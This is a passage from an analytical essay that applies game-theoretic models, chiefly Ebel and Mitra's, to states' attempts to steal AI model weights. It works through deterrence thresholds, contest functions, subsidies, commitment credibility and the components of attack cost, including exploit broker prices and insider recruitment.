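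Effort peaks at G/(ec) attempts, where e is about 2.718. At that point the state spends G/e, or about 37% of its gain, and succeeds 63% of the time. The 37% resembles Gordon and Loeb's limit on defensive spending because the share of G that the state spends is the same expression, t · e^(−t), with t now equal to λy.

The chance of theft falls throughout, even while the state is trying harder. An extra attempt matters only if all the others fail. When each attempt is less likely to work, the state will pay for another only if that total failure is more likely, so it stops at a higher risk of ending up with nothing. The chance of total failure is c/(Gλ), which doubles when λ halves. In the table, the first $25 million raises it from about 9% to about 20%.

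In Ebel and Mitra's model, a state never fully cancels an improvement in defence by making more attempts. An earlier example had the state double its attempts when the developer halved s, the chance that each attempt succeeds, which left the chance of theft almost unchanged. In the model, doubling always costs the state more than it gains, though a state with a very large G comes close to doing it. When G is $10 billion, halving s from 10% to 5% raises the number of attempts from 44 to 77, and the chance of theft falls only from 99% to 98%. Whether that reduction is worth the money depends on how much the defender would lose from a theft.

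On the rising part of this curve, a developer could easily misread the number of attacks against it. More attempts after a security upgrade may mean that the upgrade is working, and fewer may mean that the state is already confident of success.

Ebel and Mitra compare the curve to an arms race in which the attacker matches the defender's escalation for a while, then cuts back and finally gives up. They are tempted to see the end of the Cold War the same way. The analogy is loose, because in their game the defender commits to its protection once and the attacker replies once, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union responded to each other for decades.

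In *Attackers' Motivation and Security Investment*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2007) find that attackers rationally put more effort into systems with low security, which seems to contradict the rising part of the curve. One way to reconcile the two results is to consider how many models would satisfy the attacker. A state that wants one particular model has to work harder when its developer improves security, whereas a state that would accept any of several similar models can turn to a developer with weaker security. Hausken (2006) analyses this kind of substitution between firms. In his model, the attack on each firm grows with the value of its assets and the inefficiency of its security spending. A developer with a unique model should therefore expect attackers to work harder as its security improves, while one whose model has close rivals should expect to divert some attacks to them.

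### Other contest functions

Ebel and Mitra's formula for the chance of theft is one example of a contest function, which turns the efforts of both sides into a probability of success. Economists more often use a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying and other competitions for a prize. If the attacker's effort is x and the defender's is z, the attacker wins with probability

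x^m / (x^m + z^m).

The parameter m measures how strongly the ratio of the two efforts affects the result. With m = 1, each additional unit of effort by either side brings a smaller return. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, describes this version as well suited to cybersecurity investment.

With m = 1 and a defence already in place, the attacker's best effort is √(Gz/c) − z. This effort also rises and then falls as z grows. It peaks when the attacker spends a quarter of G and succeeds half the time, and it reaches zero when z equals G/c, the amount of effort the state could buy with its whole gain. The chance of theft is 1 − √(cz/G), which again falls throughout as z grows.

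Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, find the same pattern with a different model. An attacker and a defender race to find a flaw in an AI system, and the attacker's probability of winning is its search rate divided by the sum of both rates, which is Tullock's formula with m = 1. After a successful attack, the attacker profits until the defender repairs the system. The attacker does not enter the race when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold that rises with the value of the exploit and falls with the cost of searching for it.

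Fast repair therefore helps to deter attackers in their model, because it shortens the time in which they can profit. This doesn't work for weights, since a developer can't repair a theft. The closest equivalent is releasing better models quickly, so that a stolen copy loses its advantage sooner.

In the ratio form, a defender can drive the attacker to zero effort only by committing to its defence in advance. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that if both sides choose their effort at the same time, neither peace nor one-sided surrender can be a stable outcome. If the attacker gave up, the defender would have no reason to keep spending and would cut its effort to almost nothing, and a tiny attack would then almost certainly succeed. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) uses the same reasoning to prove that both sides make some effort in any equilibrium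 where neither randomises. To deter a state, a developer therefore has to keep paying for security in years when nobody attacks, and the state has to believe that it will.

If m is less than 1, the marginal return on effort grows without limit as effort approaches zero, so some attack is worthwhile against any finite defence. If m is greater than 1, small attacks achieve little, and the state abruptly stops attacking once the defence is strong enough.

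Hirshleifer considered the ratio form unrealistic because surrender does happen. He proposed a formula based on the difference between the two efforts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(z − x))),

where k measures how much a given difference counts. A side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, so giving up can be its best choice even when both sides move at once. In one of his examples k is 0.04, and the sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The first side spends about 66 and wins with probability 0.93, while the second spends nothing.

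The same formula gives a very different forecast if the defender moves first. If the attacker values the prize at 400, as in the example, it spends 66 more than the defender, so any defence spending below about 307 leaves its chance of success at 93%. Once the defender has spent about 307, the attacker would have to spend about 373, or 93% of the prize, and it stops spending completely.

The difference form awkwardly implies that a state would have some chance of getting the weights without trying, which could happen only if someone leaked them. But the sudden collapse in effort that it predicts may describe high-end espionage better than a smooth curve does. If a system at RAND's SL4 does stop most standard state operations, small increases in effort achieve little until the state moves up to a higher class of operation.

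In every formula except the ratio form with m below 1, a strong enough, lasting defence can end the attacks. The formulas differ in what a defender gains by spending less than such a defence requires, and no one has measured which of them fits attacks on AI developers.

### Independent attempts

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, s, whatever happened to the others, and that the attacker knows s, perhaps from reconnaissance. Their numbers depend most on the assumption that attempts are independent. In practice, attempts against one company meet the same staff and systems, so they tend to fail together.

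Suppose there is an even chance that the developer's defences contain a usable weakness. If they do, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if they don't, every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 5% chance of success. But the state, planning for G of $1 billion, now makes only about 16 attempts instead of 32, and the chance of theft is about 40% instead of 80%. The threshold hardly changes, because it depends only on the first attempt.

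Dependence can also help the attacker. In the Cold War model, each weapon was more likely to get through when the attacker sent more. Many simultaneous intrusions might similarly overwhelm a security team.

The model also assumes that the state pays for every planned attempt, even if the first one succeeds. A state that made one attempt at a time could stop as soon as it had the weights. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and G at $1 billion, each new attempt has an expected value of $50 million and costs $10 million, no matter how many have failed. The state would keep trying until it succeeded, after 20 attempts and $200 million on average. Theft would therefore be certain, and defence would only delay it unless s fell below the threshold, in which case the attacks would stop.

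A single OC4 operation can outlast a model's lead, so a state that wants one particular model has to run most of its theft attempts at once. But a state that wants whatever model the developer holds at the time can try again every year. For that state, the threshold is a better guide than the chance of theft given in the table.

### Failures that alert the defender

A failed attempt may also reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of exposing the state, after which the developer closes every route. If the state makes one attempt at a time, it eventually succeeds only a third of the time, because each attempt is twice as likely to expose it as to succeed.

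That limit holds whether the weights are worth $1 billion or $10 billion to the state, whereas in the basic model the larger value raises the chance of theft to 98%. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% per attempt would lower the limit to 20%. Detection is therefore especially useful against a state that values the weights so highly that cost alone would not stop it. The example favours the defender, though, because a real developer might find one intrusion and miss another, and the state could return later by a new route.

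### Fixed costs and skilled staff

Ebel and Mitra note that real costs are unlikely to rise in a straight line and may include large fixed costs. A state that had to spend $150 million on reconnaissance or specialised tools before its first attempt would attack only if it expected to gain more than that from the attempts themselves. According to the table, it would give up when the chance of success per attempt fell to about 2%, rather than 1%, dropping straight from about 35 attempts to none.

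*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about wars over territory, suggesting that any fixed cost of taking part would discourage attacks. The effect is probably weaker for the leading cyber powers, which already have the infrastructure and teams, than for a government building its capability from nothing, which faces the full fixed cost.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. At OC4 staffing of about 100 people per attempt, 32 simultaneous attempts would need about 3,200 people, and 77 would need about 7,700. Even a top cyber power must also use its yearly capacity for such operations on military, diplomatic and commercial targets.

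Suppose the state can spare only ten teams for one developer, and each team makes one attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the state succeeds 40% of the time. Halving the chance per attempt lowers the risk of theft to about 22%, because the state would like to make more attempts but cannot. As long as the limit binds, the attacker's effort doesn't respond to defence, so the one-sided calculation is a reasonable guide. In the $1 billion example, the limit binds when the chance per attempt is between about 1.1% and 30%. The limit could weaken if AI systems took over work that now needs experts, because each attempt would cost less and the state could make more of them.

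### Attitudes to risk and failure

The model's attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a 1% chance of $1 billion at $10 million. Governments may not be, since an intelligence service might fear the scandal of a failed operation. If the expected diplomatic damage added $20 million to the cost of each attempt, the state in the main example would make about 10 attempts instead of 32, and the chance of theft would fall from 80% to about 42%.

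A government that feared falling permanently behind a rival might instead overpay, spending $30 million for that 1% chance. The CIA may have done something similar when it pursued the Soviet submarine despite early odds of 10%. The state would then keep attacking until the chance of success fell to about 0.33%, and the developer's cost of deterring it would rise from $226 million to about $726 million. Deterring a cautious government that would pay only $5 million for the same chance would cost about $100 million. Ebel and Mitra leave irrational attackers to future work but suggest that a defender could prepare for them by planning for the worst case.

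## Whether the defender should deter, reduce the risk or accept it

A developer that can predict a state's response can plan its spending around it. In the model of Ebel and Mitra, the developer commits to its protection first, knowing how many attempts the state will then make. It chooses the defensive effort z that minimises its expected loss plus its spending. While the state still attacks, that total is

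L · [1 − c/(Gλ)] + d · z,

where L is the developer's loss from a theft, d is the cost of a unit of effort and the bracket is the chance of theft. As before, G is the state's gain, c is its cost per attempt and λ is −ln(1 − s), where s is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Once z reaches the price of deterrence, the state stops attacking and only the spending remains. Spending more than that buys nothing.

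### Three possible decisions

Ebel and Mitra prove that, for a broad class of formulas linking spending to s, the developer's best choice is always one of three: spend enough to deter the attacker ("all in"), spend "some" and accept the remaining risk, or spend nothing.

In the running example, the state values the weights at $1 billion and pays $10 million per attempt. Each attempt starts with a 10% chance of success, and the developer's first $25 million of security spending halves that chance. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, its expected loss is $905 million when it spends nothing. Spending $100 million reduces the sum of spending and expected loss to $605 million, and spending $226 million deters the state, which removes the expected loss entirely. Each dollar up to that threshold removes about $4 of expected loss, so the developer should spend the full $226 million.

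A developer that would lose only $100 million faces the same state and the same price of deterrence, but each dollar spent on deterrence removes only 40 cents of expected loss. Its best choice is to spend nothing and accept a 91% chance of theft. Deterring the state and accepting the risk cost the same when the loss is about $250 million, and the developer would then be willing to spend $226 million on deterrence.

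Partial spending is hardly ever the best choice in this example because each dollar saves almost the same amount. It can be the best choice if the cost of further protection rises faster. Suppose the first $25 million still halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, but halving it again takes another $100 million instead of another $50 million, and so on. Deterrence then costs about $833 million. The developer with $1 billion at stake does best to spend about $292 million, which leaves a 40% chance of theft and a total cost of $697 million.

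### The loss-to-gain ratio

Ebel and Mitra show that L, d, G and c affect the trade-off between loss and spending only through the ratio

R = (L/d) / (G/c) = Lc/(Gd).

L/d is the amount of effort the developer could buy by spending as much as it stands to lose, and G/c is the number of attempts the state could buy by spending as much as it stands to gain. A high R favours deterrence. If R is large enough, full deterrence is the best choice for every starting vulnerability likely to arise in practice.

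What counts as large depends on how well protection works. If effort is measured in dollars, so that d is 1, R in the running example is the $1 billion loss divided by 100 attempts, or $10 million. Spending $25 million on protection halves the starting chance per attempt, so the developer should deter the state if that chance is below $10 million divided by $25 million, or 40%. If the developer would lose only $100 million, the limit is 4%, and its starting chance of 10% is too high to justify deterrence.

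Doubling the cost of each attempt raises R as much as doubling the developer's loss does. Cutting off the state's alternatives lowers R. In the earlier distillation example, completely blocking distillation raised the state's willingness to pay for the weights from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, which would reduce R by 44%. A developer that could only just justify deterrence before would no longer be able to justify it.

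### Why the choice can jump

Ebel and Mitra work through an example in which L and G are both $100,000 and each attempt costs $10,000. They use Gordon and Loeb's formula s = v^(αz+1), where v is the starting chance that an attempt succeeds, with α at 0.0001 and d at $1. The developer should deter the attacker completely if v is below about 0.80 and spend nothing if it is higher. Just below that threshold, deterrence costs about $94,000.

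The table applies their formulas to a system with v at exactly 0.80. Attempts can be fractional because the model treats effort as continuous.

| Developer's spending | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of theft | Loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.7 | 94% | $93,800 |
| $26,000 (best in the one-sided model) | 45% | 3.0 | 83% | $109,100 |
| $95,400 (price of deterrence) | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | $95,400 |

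The budget from the one-sided model is the worst of the three. It lowers the expected loss by only about $10,600 because the attacker nearly doubles its attempts. Ebel and Mitra warn that partly improving a weak system's defences can move it into the range where attackers try hardest. By their formula, the chance of theft always falls as defence improves, so more spending can raise the sum of loss and spending but not, contrary to their suggestion, the expected loss itself.

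Near the point where the developer's best choice switches from deterring theft to accepting the risk, a small error in estimating v changes the best budget from 94% of L to zero. The developer loses little by choosing wrongly, since the two options cost it almost the same. But spending nothing makes theft nearly certain, while the larger budget prevents it, so the choice matters a great deal to anyone else the theft would harm.

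Their second example uses a different formula for protection, with L at $100,000, G at $70,000 and each attempt costing $3,500. The best choice switches from full deterrence to spending nothing when v is about 0.65. Partial spending becomes optimal only above about 0.92, and even then it never exceeds about $600. In *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers*, Hausken (2017) models two firms that defend before two hackers attack. Each side's effort rises and then falls as the other's grows, so here too the defenders can cut back.

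### Why the 37% limit fails

Ebel and Mitra find that the best budget can approach all of L when the attacker responds, far above the one-sided model's limit of 37% of the expected loss. That limit depends on log-convexity, a condition of diminishing returns. Lelarge derives this condition from a developer who chooses among independent layers of protection, each of which multiplies the risk by some factor. The developer buys the layers with the best value first, so later dollars achieve less.

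That argument still applies to s, the chance that one attempt succeeds, but not to the chance of theft. In the running example, the first $43 million lowers the chance of theft from 91% to 73%, about a fifth of the risk. The last $43 million needed to deter the state lowers it from 17% to zero. The final dollars cut the risk by the largest proportion because they persuade the state to give up.

A company that applied the 37% rule to a state attacker would therefore tend to stop just where further spending pays best.

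### A race between discovery and repair

Majumdar and Chavan get a smoother answer from their race to find a flaw in an AI system. If the attacker puts in effort y, it finds the flaw at rate ry, where r is its discovery rate per unit of effort. The defender finds it at rate h, and the attacker wins the race with probability ry/(ry + h). It then gains G per unit of time, and the defender loses L per unit of time, until the defender repairs the system. If repair happens at rate q, a successful exploit lasts 1/q on average, and the attacker's expected net gain is

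(G/q) · ry/(ry + h) − c · y.

The attacker's best effort is

y\* = [√(Grh/(cq)) − h] / r,

or zero if this is negative. The attacker stays out when h · q is at least Gr/c. Below that threshold, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(hqc/(Gr)).

Now hold the repair speed fixed and let d be the cost of raising h by one unit. The square root means that the first improvements in discovery lower the risk most and later ones lower it less. Deterrence is worth buying only if the last unit still pays for itself. At the threshold, h equals Gr/(cq), and another unit lowers the chance of compromise by 1/(2h), or qc/(2Gr). Each compromise costs the defender L/q, so the last unit saves Lc/(2Gr). Full deterrence therefore pays only if

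d ≤ Lc/(2Gr),

which is the same as requiring Ebel and Mitra's ratio R to be at least 2r. If d is somewhat higher, the defender should improve discovery but stop short of deterrence. If d is higher than the saving from even the first unit, it should spend nothing extra.

In their numerical experiments, Majumdar and Chavan set G at 4, L at 8, and c, r and both starting rates at 1. These normalised values are illustrative and not based on real attack data. With repair fixed, their formulas give the following results.

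| Cost of a unit of discovery, d | Best discovery rate | Chance of compromise | Loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 (no extra spending) | 50% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 33% | 3.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

In the race model, the defender's spending changes gradually. The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how risk falls as spending rises. In Ebel and Mitra's examples, the last dollars before the threshold are worth at least as much as the earlier ones, so a developer should usually spend enough to reach the threshold or spend nothing. In the race model, the earliest spending is worth the most, and a moderate budget is often best. Nobody has measured which pattern fits attacks on AI developers.

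Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's cost while keeping d at 0.6. With repair fixed, the chance of compromise under the defender's best policy is 79% when a unit of attack effort costs 0.125 and 58% when it costs 0.25. Deterrence becomes worthwhile when the unit cost reaches 0.6, as the condition on d predicts. Their simulations of the race match the formulas closely, but this only confirms the algebra, since the simulations use the same assumptions.

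A defender that can also pay for faster repair does better against cheap attacks. With attack effort at 0.125, it should put all its extra money into repair, which reduces its total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. With attack effort at 0.25, paying for both leaves the chance of compromise at 58%, but the expected time the system spends compromised falls from 0.58 to 0.25.

### What changes when the harm is a final theft

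These benefits of repair disappear when the attacker copies a model's weights, because a 58% chance of theft is just as bad however quickly the developer reacts. The version with fixed repair fits weight theft best, with G and L as the total gain and loss from a theft instead of amounts per unit of time. The condition d ≤ Lc/(2Gr) stays the same because the repair speed cancels out.

The developer still loses a cheaper way to deter the attacker. At an attack cost of 0.6, deterrence costs 3.40 when the defender can buy only discovery, about a third more than the 2.58 it costs when the defender can buy both discovery and repair.

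The race also ends once the defender finds the flaw, but a state that wants the weights can then look for another flaw or recruit an employee. Majumdar and Chavan count costs and losses for one opportunity at a time. A developer facing a series of opportunities has to win nearly every race, so d should include the cost of maintaining the same discovery rate throughout.

### When the state gains more than the lab loses

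In both models, deterrence is harder to justify as the state's gain G grows relative to the lab's loss L. If G equals L, full deterrence is worthwhile in the race model when d is at most c/(2r). If G is ten times L, the limit falls to c/(20r), so defence has to be ten times cheaper relative to attack.

A state could plausibly value the weights at far more than the lab would lose from their theft, because the state has strategic reasons for wanting them and the lab could keep selling access to a stolen model. Suppose the lab in the running example would still lose $1 billion, but the state values the weights at $10 billion. The threshold chance per attempt falls from about 1% to 0.1%, and the cost of deterrence rises from $226 million to about $2.5 billion, which is more than the lab would lose from the theft. Each dollar of protection removes only about 40 cents of the lab's expected loss,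 so its best choice is to spend nothing more and accept a 99% chance of theft.

The lab's country might have far more at stake than the lab. If its companies, government and armed forces would together lose $10 billion, each dollar spent on protection would save the country about $4, and deterrence would be well worth its $2.5 billion cost. In this example, a country should want deterrence whenever its total loss would exceed about $2.5 billion.

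Lelarge proves a similar result for network users who protect themselves against spreading malware. They always invest less than is best for everyone, because part of the benefit goes to others.

A government could close the gap by paying part of the cost of deterrence. In the example, the lab would contribute up to about $990 million for complete deterrence, because that is its expected loss without deterrence, and the government would have to cover the remaining $1.5 billion. If the government instead paid for half the necessary protection and left the rest to the lab, the chance of theft would fall to about 50%, but the lab would add nothing. A subsidy would work better if the lab had to reach full protection to receive it. Liability could also lead the lab to pay for full protection if it raised the lab's expected loss from a theft above the price of deterrence. But a lab would ignore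 any part of the penalty it could not pay, and in that case a subsidy would be more dependable.

The prediction that a lab would spend nothing is too strong. Labs also have to keep out criminals, competitors and disgruntled employees, who are willing to spend much less on stealing the weights, and the security they buy for that purpose determines a state's initial odds of success. Ebel and Mitra also assume a risk-neutral defender and leave a risk-averse one to future work. A company that might not survive a theft would pay more than its expected loss to avoid one. Even with both qualifications, the lab still has an incentive to buy less security than its country needs.

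### The advantage of moving first

Deterrence in these models requires the state to see the defence before it decides whether to attack. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) measures what a defender gains from this by comparing two versions of a game about protecting roads, power grids and similar systems. The two sides choose at the same time in one version, while in the other the defender commits first and the attacker sees the defender's choice. The attacker can hit one facility or none, and full protection makes a facility immune. The defender can also protect a facility partially, which Wu and Amin treat as protecting it with some probability.

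Suppose a successful attack on a single site would cost the defender $1 billion and bring the attacker the same amount, and an attempt costs $400 million. If the defender protects the site with 60% probability, the attacker's expected gain is 0.4 × $1 billion = $400 million, which equals the cost of the attempt, so it has no reason to attack. Wu and Amin's formulas give these results for three prices of full protection.

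| Cost of full protection | Both choose at once | Defender commits first |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 60% protection, attack half the time, total cost $500 million | 60% protection, no attack, total cost $300 million |
| $1.2 billion | No protection, certain attack, total cost $1 billion | 60% protection, no attack, total cost $720 million |
| $2 billion | No protection, certain attack, total cost $1 billion | No protection, certain attack, total cost $1 billion |

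When protection is cheap, the defender makes the same effort whether it commits first or both sides choose at once, but committing first stops the attacks. If both choose at once, the attacker still attacks with some probability, because if it never did, the defender would lower its protection. At the middle price, deterring the attack takes more effort than the defender would otherwise make, but still costs less than suffering it. When protection is too expensive, the defender gains nothing by moving first.

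To deter attacks, a defender with several vulnerable facilities has to protect all of them. In Wu and Amin's example of three roads, the average traveller's cost rises from 17 to 20, 19 or 18, depending on which road the attacker disables. If an attack costs 0.5, deterrence requires protecting the three roads with probabilities of 83%, 75% and 50%. If protection on any road is lower than that, the attacker is certain to attack. A lab that keeps copies of its weights in several places has the same problem.

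Wu and Amin assume that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. If the attacker in the single-site example gained $10 billion from a theft that cost the defender $1 billion, protection would have to reach 96% instead of 60%.

*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) finds that ordinary firms also do best when they invest before the hacker chooses how much effort to make. Even when both choose at once, a firm that accounts for the hacker's response does better than one that treats the hacker's effort as fixed, unless the second firm estimates that effort accurately. Such firms gradually close the gap if they learn from past attacks. An AI lab would learn more slowly, because advanced groups can stay hidden in a network for months and sometimes for years.

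Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, find that the game-theoretic approach usually costs firms less than the one-sided approach, but it requires estimates of what attackers stand to gain, which are hard to obtain. They argue that the attack probability used in the one-sided approach is easier to estimate. That advantage is smaller for model weights, because there is no public record of confirmed thefts from which to estimate a probability.

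### When a commitment is not credible

A commitment deters only if the state can observe it. Wu and Amin cite earlier work in which the first mover loses its advantage if the other side observes its choice imperfectly. Labs keep most details of their security secret for good reason, and reconnaissance may give a state only a partial or outdated picture. An independent auditor could confirm a lab's overall level of protection without revealing how it works, although a rival state might not trust an auditor from the lab's own country. Understating or overstating that protection is a separate strategy.

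The commitment also has to last after the attacks stop. In the single-site example, where full protection costs $500 million, a defender at the 60% threshold could save $5 million by cutting protection to 59%. The attacker would then expect to gain $410 million from an attempt costing $400 million and would attack, leaving the defender with an expected loss of $410 million. A company under pressure to reduce costs could make this mistake without noticing, because nothing visible happens until the state responds. Spending somewhat above the threshold gives some protection against such mistakes.

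A state has more reason to expect some security measures to last than others. Isolated buildings and specialised hardware are expensive to install, but abandoning them saves the lab little, so a state can expect them to stay. Monitoring teams, staff vetting and access restrictions cost money every year, and a new manager can relax them quietly. The lab also has a commercial reason to relax isolation, since it earns money from a model only by running it for customers, and even RAND's SL5 makes an exception for production use. A state that expects the lab to release its model soon may wait for the weights to leave isolation.

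A legal requirement could make a commitment more believable than the lab's own promise, because the lab could not drop it when competition intensified. It would also address the difference between what the lab would lose from a theft and what its country would lose. But the requirement would have to cover every lab whose model the attacking state would accept as a substitute. Otherwise, the state could attack a lab with weaker protection.

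## What an attack costs a state

The models so far represent the cost of an attempt with one number, c, which the running example sets at $10 million. For a real intelligence service, c combines several costs, and only some of them appear in a budget. An attempt takes money and the time of skilled people who could have worked on another target. It may also expose secret tools that the state then has to replace, and it may bring punishment. Let b be the chance that an attempt exposes the tools and X the cost of replacing them. Let a be the chance that the victim traces the attempt to the state and P the damage that punishment would do. Then

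c = money + staff time + b · X + a · P.

As an invented example, the $10 million could consist of $3 million in cash, $4 million for the work the team would otherwise have done, $2 million for a 40% chance of losing tools worth $5 million, and $1 million for a 5% chance of a punishment that would cost the state $20 million. If a war raised the value of that other work to $50 million, c would rise to $56 million, although the state would spend no more cash.

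Staff are probably the largest expense in most operations. The budget RAND gives for a standard state operation is at most $100,000 per team member for a year's work, so salaries alone could use it up.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Before its first attempt, a state has to train operators, write tools and set up networks of relay machines that hide where its attacks come from. It pays for these once and uses them against many targets. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that built its own scanning platform and relay network. Its employer's clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. The group worked from May 2018 to June 2026, and its targets included NASA, the US Senate and Department of Energy laboratories. Adding an AI developer to those targets would not have increased the cost of the platform.

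Suppose it costs $200 million to build such a capability and $10 million to make each attempt. A newcomer that wants only one model would have to spend $210 million to make its first attempt, while a state that already has the capability would spend only $10 million. If that state runs a hundred operations, the average cost is $12 million, but its decision about one more target still depends on the $10 million.

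A state can also keep its access to a network after the operation that funded the intrusion ends. An intruder who has spent years inside a cloud provider or a software supplier may be able to reach a new customer of that company cheaply. If existing access cut the cost of an attempt to $2 million, the developer in the running example would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to 0.2% instead of 1%. The price of deterrence would rise from $226 million to about $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion the developer would lose from a theft. A developer that assumes its attacker has no existing access could therefore underestimate the price of deterrence by a factor of five.

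### The price of software exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to get into a system. The most valuable exploits use zero-day flaws, for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix. Brokers buy them from independent researchers and sell them to governments and other clients, and some publish lists of what they will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected these lists in early 2026. The table gives some of the offers from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates.

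| What the exploit breaks into | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by its owner | $5 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Server software that separates virtual machines | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| Firewalls and routers from Cisco, Fortinet and others | $100,000 |
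| Home routers | $50,000 |

The top prices for exploits have risen quickly. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose clients include government agencies, has offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reported, but only up to $200,000 for exploits against two common firewall brands, according to Security Affairs. Defenders pay less for the same exploits. Apple doubled its top reward for reporting an iPhone attack that needs no action by the user, from $1 million to $2 million.

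These prices are all advertised offers, and nobody publishes what brokers pay or what they charge governments. Operation Zero's chief executive told a reporter that rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists showed. The lists are more useful for comparing targets than for estimating what a state would pay.

The comparison suggests that software flaws are a small part of the cost of many operations. A $100,000 firewall exploit is 1% of a $10 million attempt, so a tenfold rise in its price would raise c by only 9%. TrendAI argues that exploits for such devices are badly underpriced for the access they give, and calls them "affordable enough to burn". The company sells security products and buys flaws through its own programme, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. However, the Russian broker's list shows the same price gap between phone and firewall exploits.

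### How long an exploit lasts

The term b · X depends on how often a state loses an exploit and how hard the exploit is to replace. The best data are old and come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of records of more than 200 exploits that a private group developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long 127 of them stayed secret, using the methods that demographers use for human lifespans. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

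In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's exploits. The average life of 6.9 years implies a faster loss, about 13% a year, if an exploit is equally likely to die at any age, as Ablon and Bogart assume. The difference probably arises because the 5.7% is a median over years that varied widely. At these rates, a stock of exploits worth $5 million loses between about $285,000 and $675,000 of its value a year, even if no one uses it.

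Ablon and Bogart studied a group that took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had found a usable flaw, although the slowest took 955 days. They conclude that an exploit's price depends mostly on its scarcity and its value to the buyer, and little on labour. A state with good researchers of its own may therefore replace a lost exploit for much less than a broker would charge, though it still has to find another flaw.

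Both figures may have changed since 2016. ForkLog reports that faster updates at Apple and Google have shortened the life of phone exploits. RAND later built a model of cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps in which each weapon has a cost, a development time and a rate of decay, but it found little reliable data on how long exploits last.

An exploit can remain useful after its discovery. Google identified Coruna, an iPhone attack kit with 23 exploits. According to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026), a surveillance company's customer used parts of it in early 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites that July, and a criminal group operating from China was using it by December. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024. Nobody knows how the kit changed hands, but Google's findings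 point to a second-hand market.

A state's loss from using an exploit therefore depends on the victim. An exploit that fails against a company with up-to-date software can still work for years against hospitals or ministries that update slowly. An AI developer that installs updates promptly and shares what it finds raises b for its own attackers, but the exploit keeps some value against other targets, so the state loses less than the full X.

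### Insiders and intelligence

Criminal cases give some idea of what governments pay insiders. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for about two decades, received more than $1.4 million in cash, bank deposits and diamonds. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst sentenced in 2025, took about $42,000 for passing military documents to a buyer apparently connected to the Chinese government.

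These payments are small beside a $10 million attempt, but they understate the cost of recruiting an employee of an AI company. They went to people who were caught, and they exclude the work of finding someone willing. If one approach in twenty succeeds and each takes $500,000 worth of an intelligence officer's time, the search alone costs $10 million. A refusal can also alert the company. Senior AI engineers are often far richer than army analysts, so money may tempt them less, although a state can also use ideology, grievance or threats against relatives.

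Intelligence about the target can cost more than the tools or the bribe. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. In a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University concluded that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

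The largest expense was learning how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges. Much of that knowledge was not on any computer, so the attackers needed human spies. The brief ranks the two sides' costs but gives no dollar amounts, so c can't be estimated from it.

Slayton considers breaking into an information network much cheaper than causing a precise physical effect, and stealing weights is normally the cheaper kind of operation. The theft would become more like Stuxnet if a developer kept the weights on an isolated network, because the state would then need to know the building, its routines and its staff. The state might still go ahead despite the higher cost. In Slayton's analysis, both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, she argues that any comparison of attack and defence has to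 include what the operation is worth to each side, as Ebel and Mitra's ratio R does.

### The cheapest path

A state can usually choose among several routes to the weights. The cost of each route is the total cost of getting past every layer of protection on it. The state uses only the cheapest route, so the cost of an attack is the cost of that route.

Suppose a state could be certain of getting the weights in any of three ways. It could go through a supplier with a poorly protected network for $5 million, recruit an insider for $50 million, or break directly into the guarded servers for $500 million. The table shows what different security upgrades would achieve, in millions of dollars.

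| Upgrade | Supplier | Insider | Servers | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5 |
| Make the servers twice as hard to attack | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Make insiders ten times as hard to recruit | 5 | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Make the supplier ten times as hard to attack | 50 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Make the supplier a hundred times as hard to attack | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
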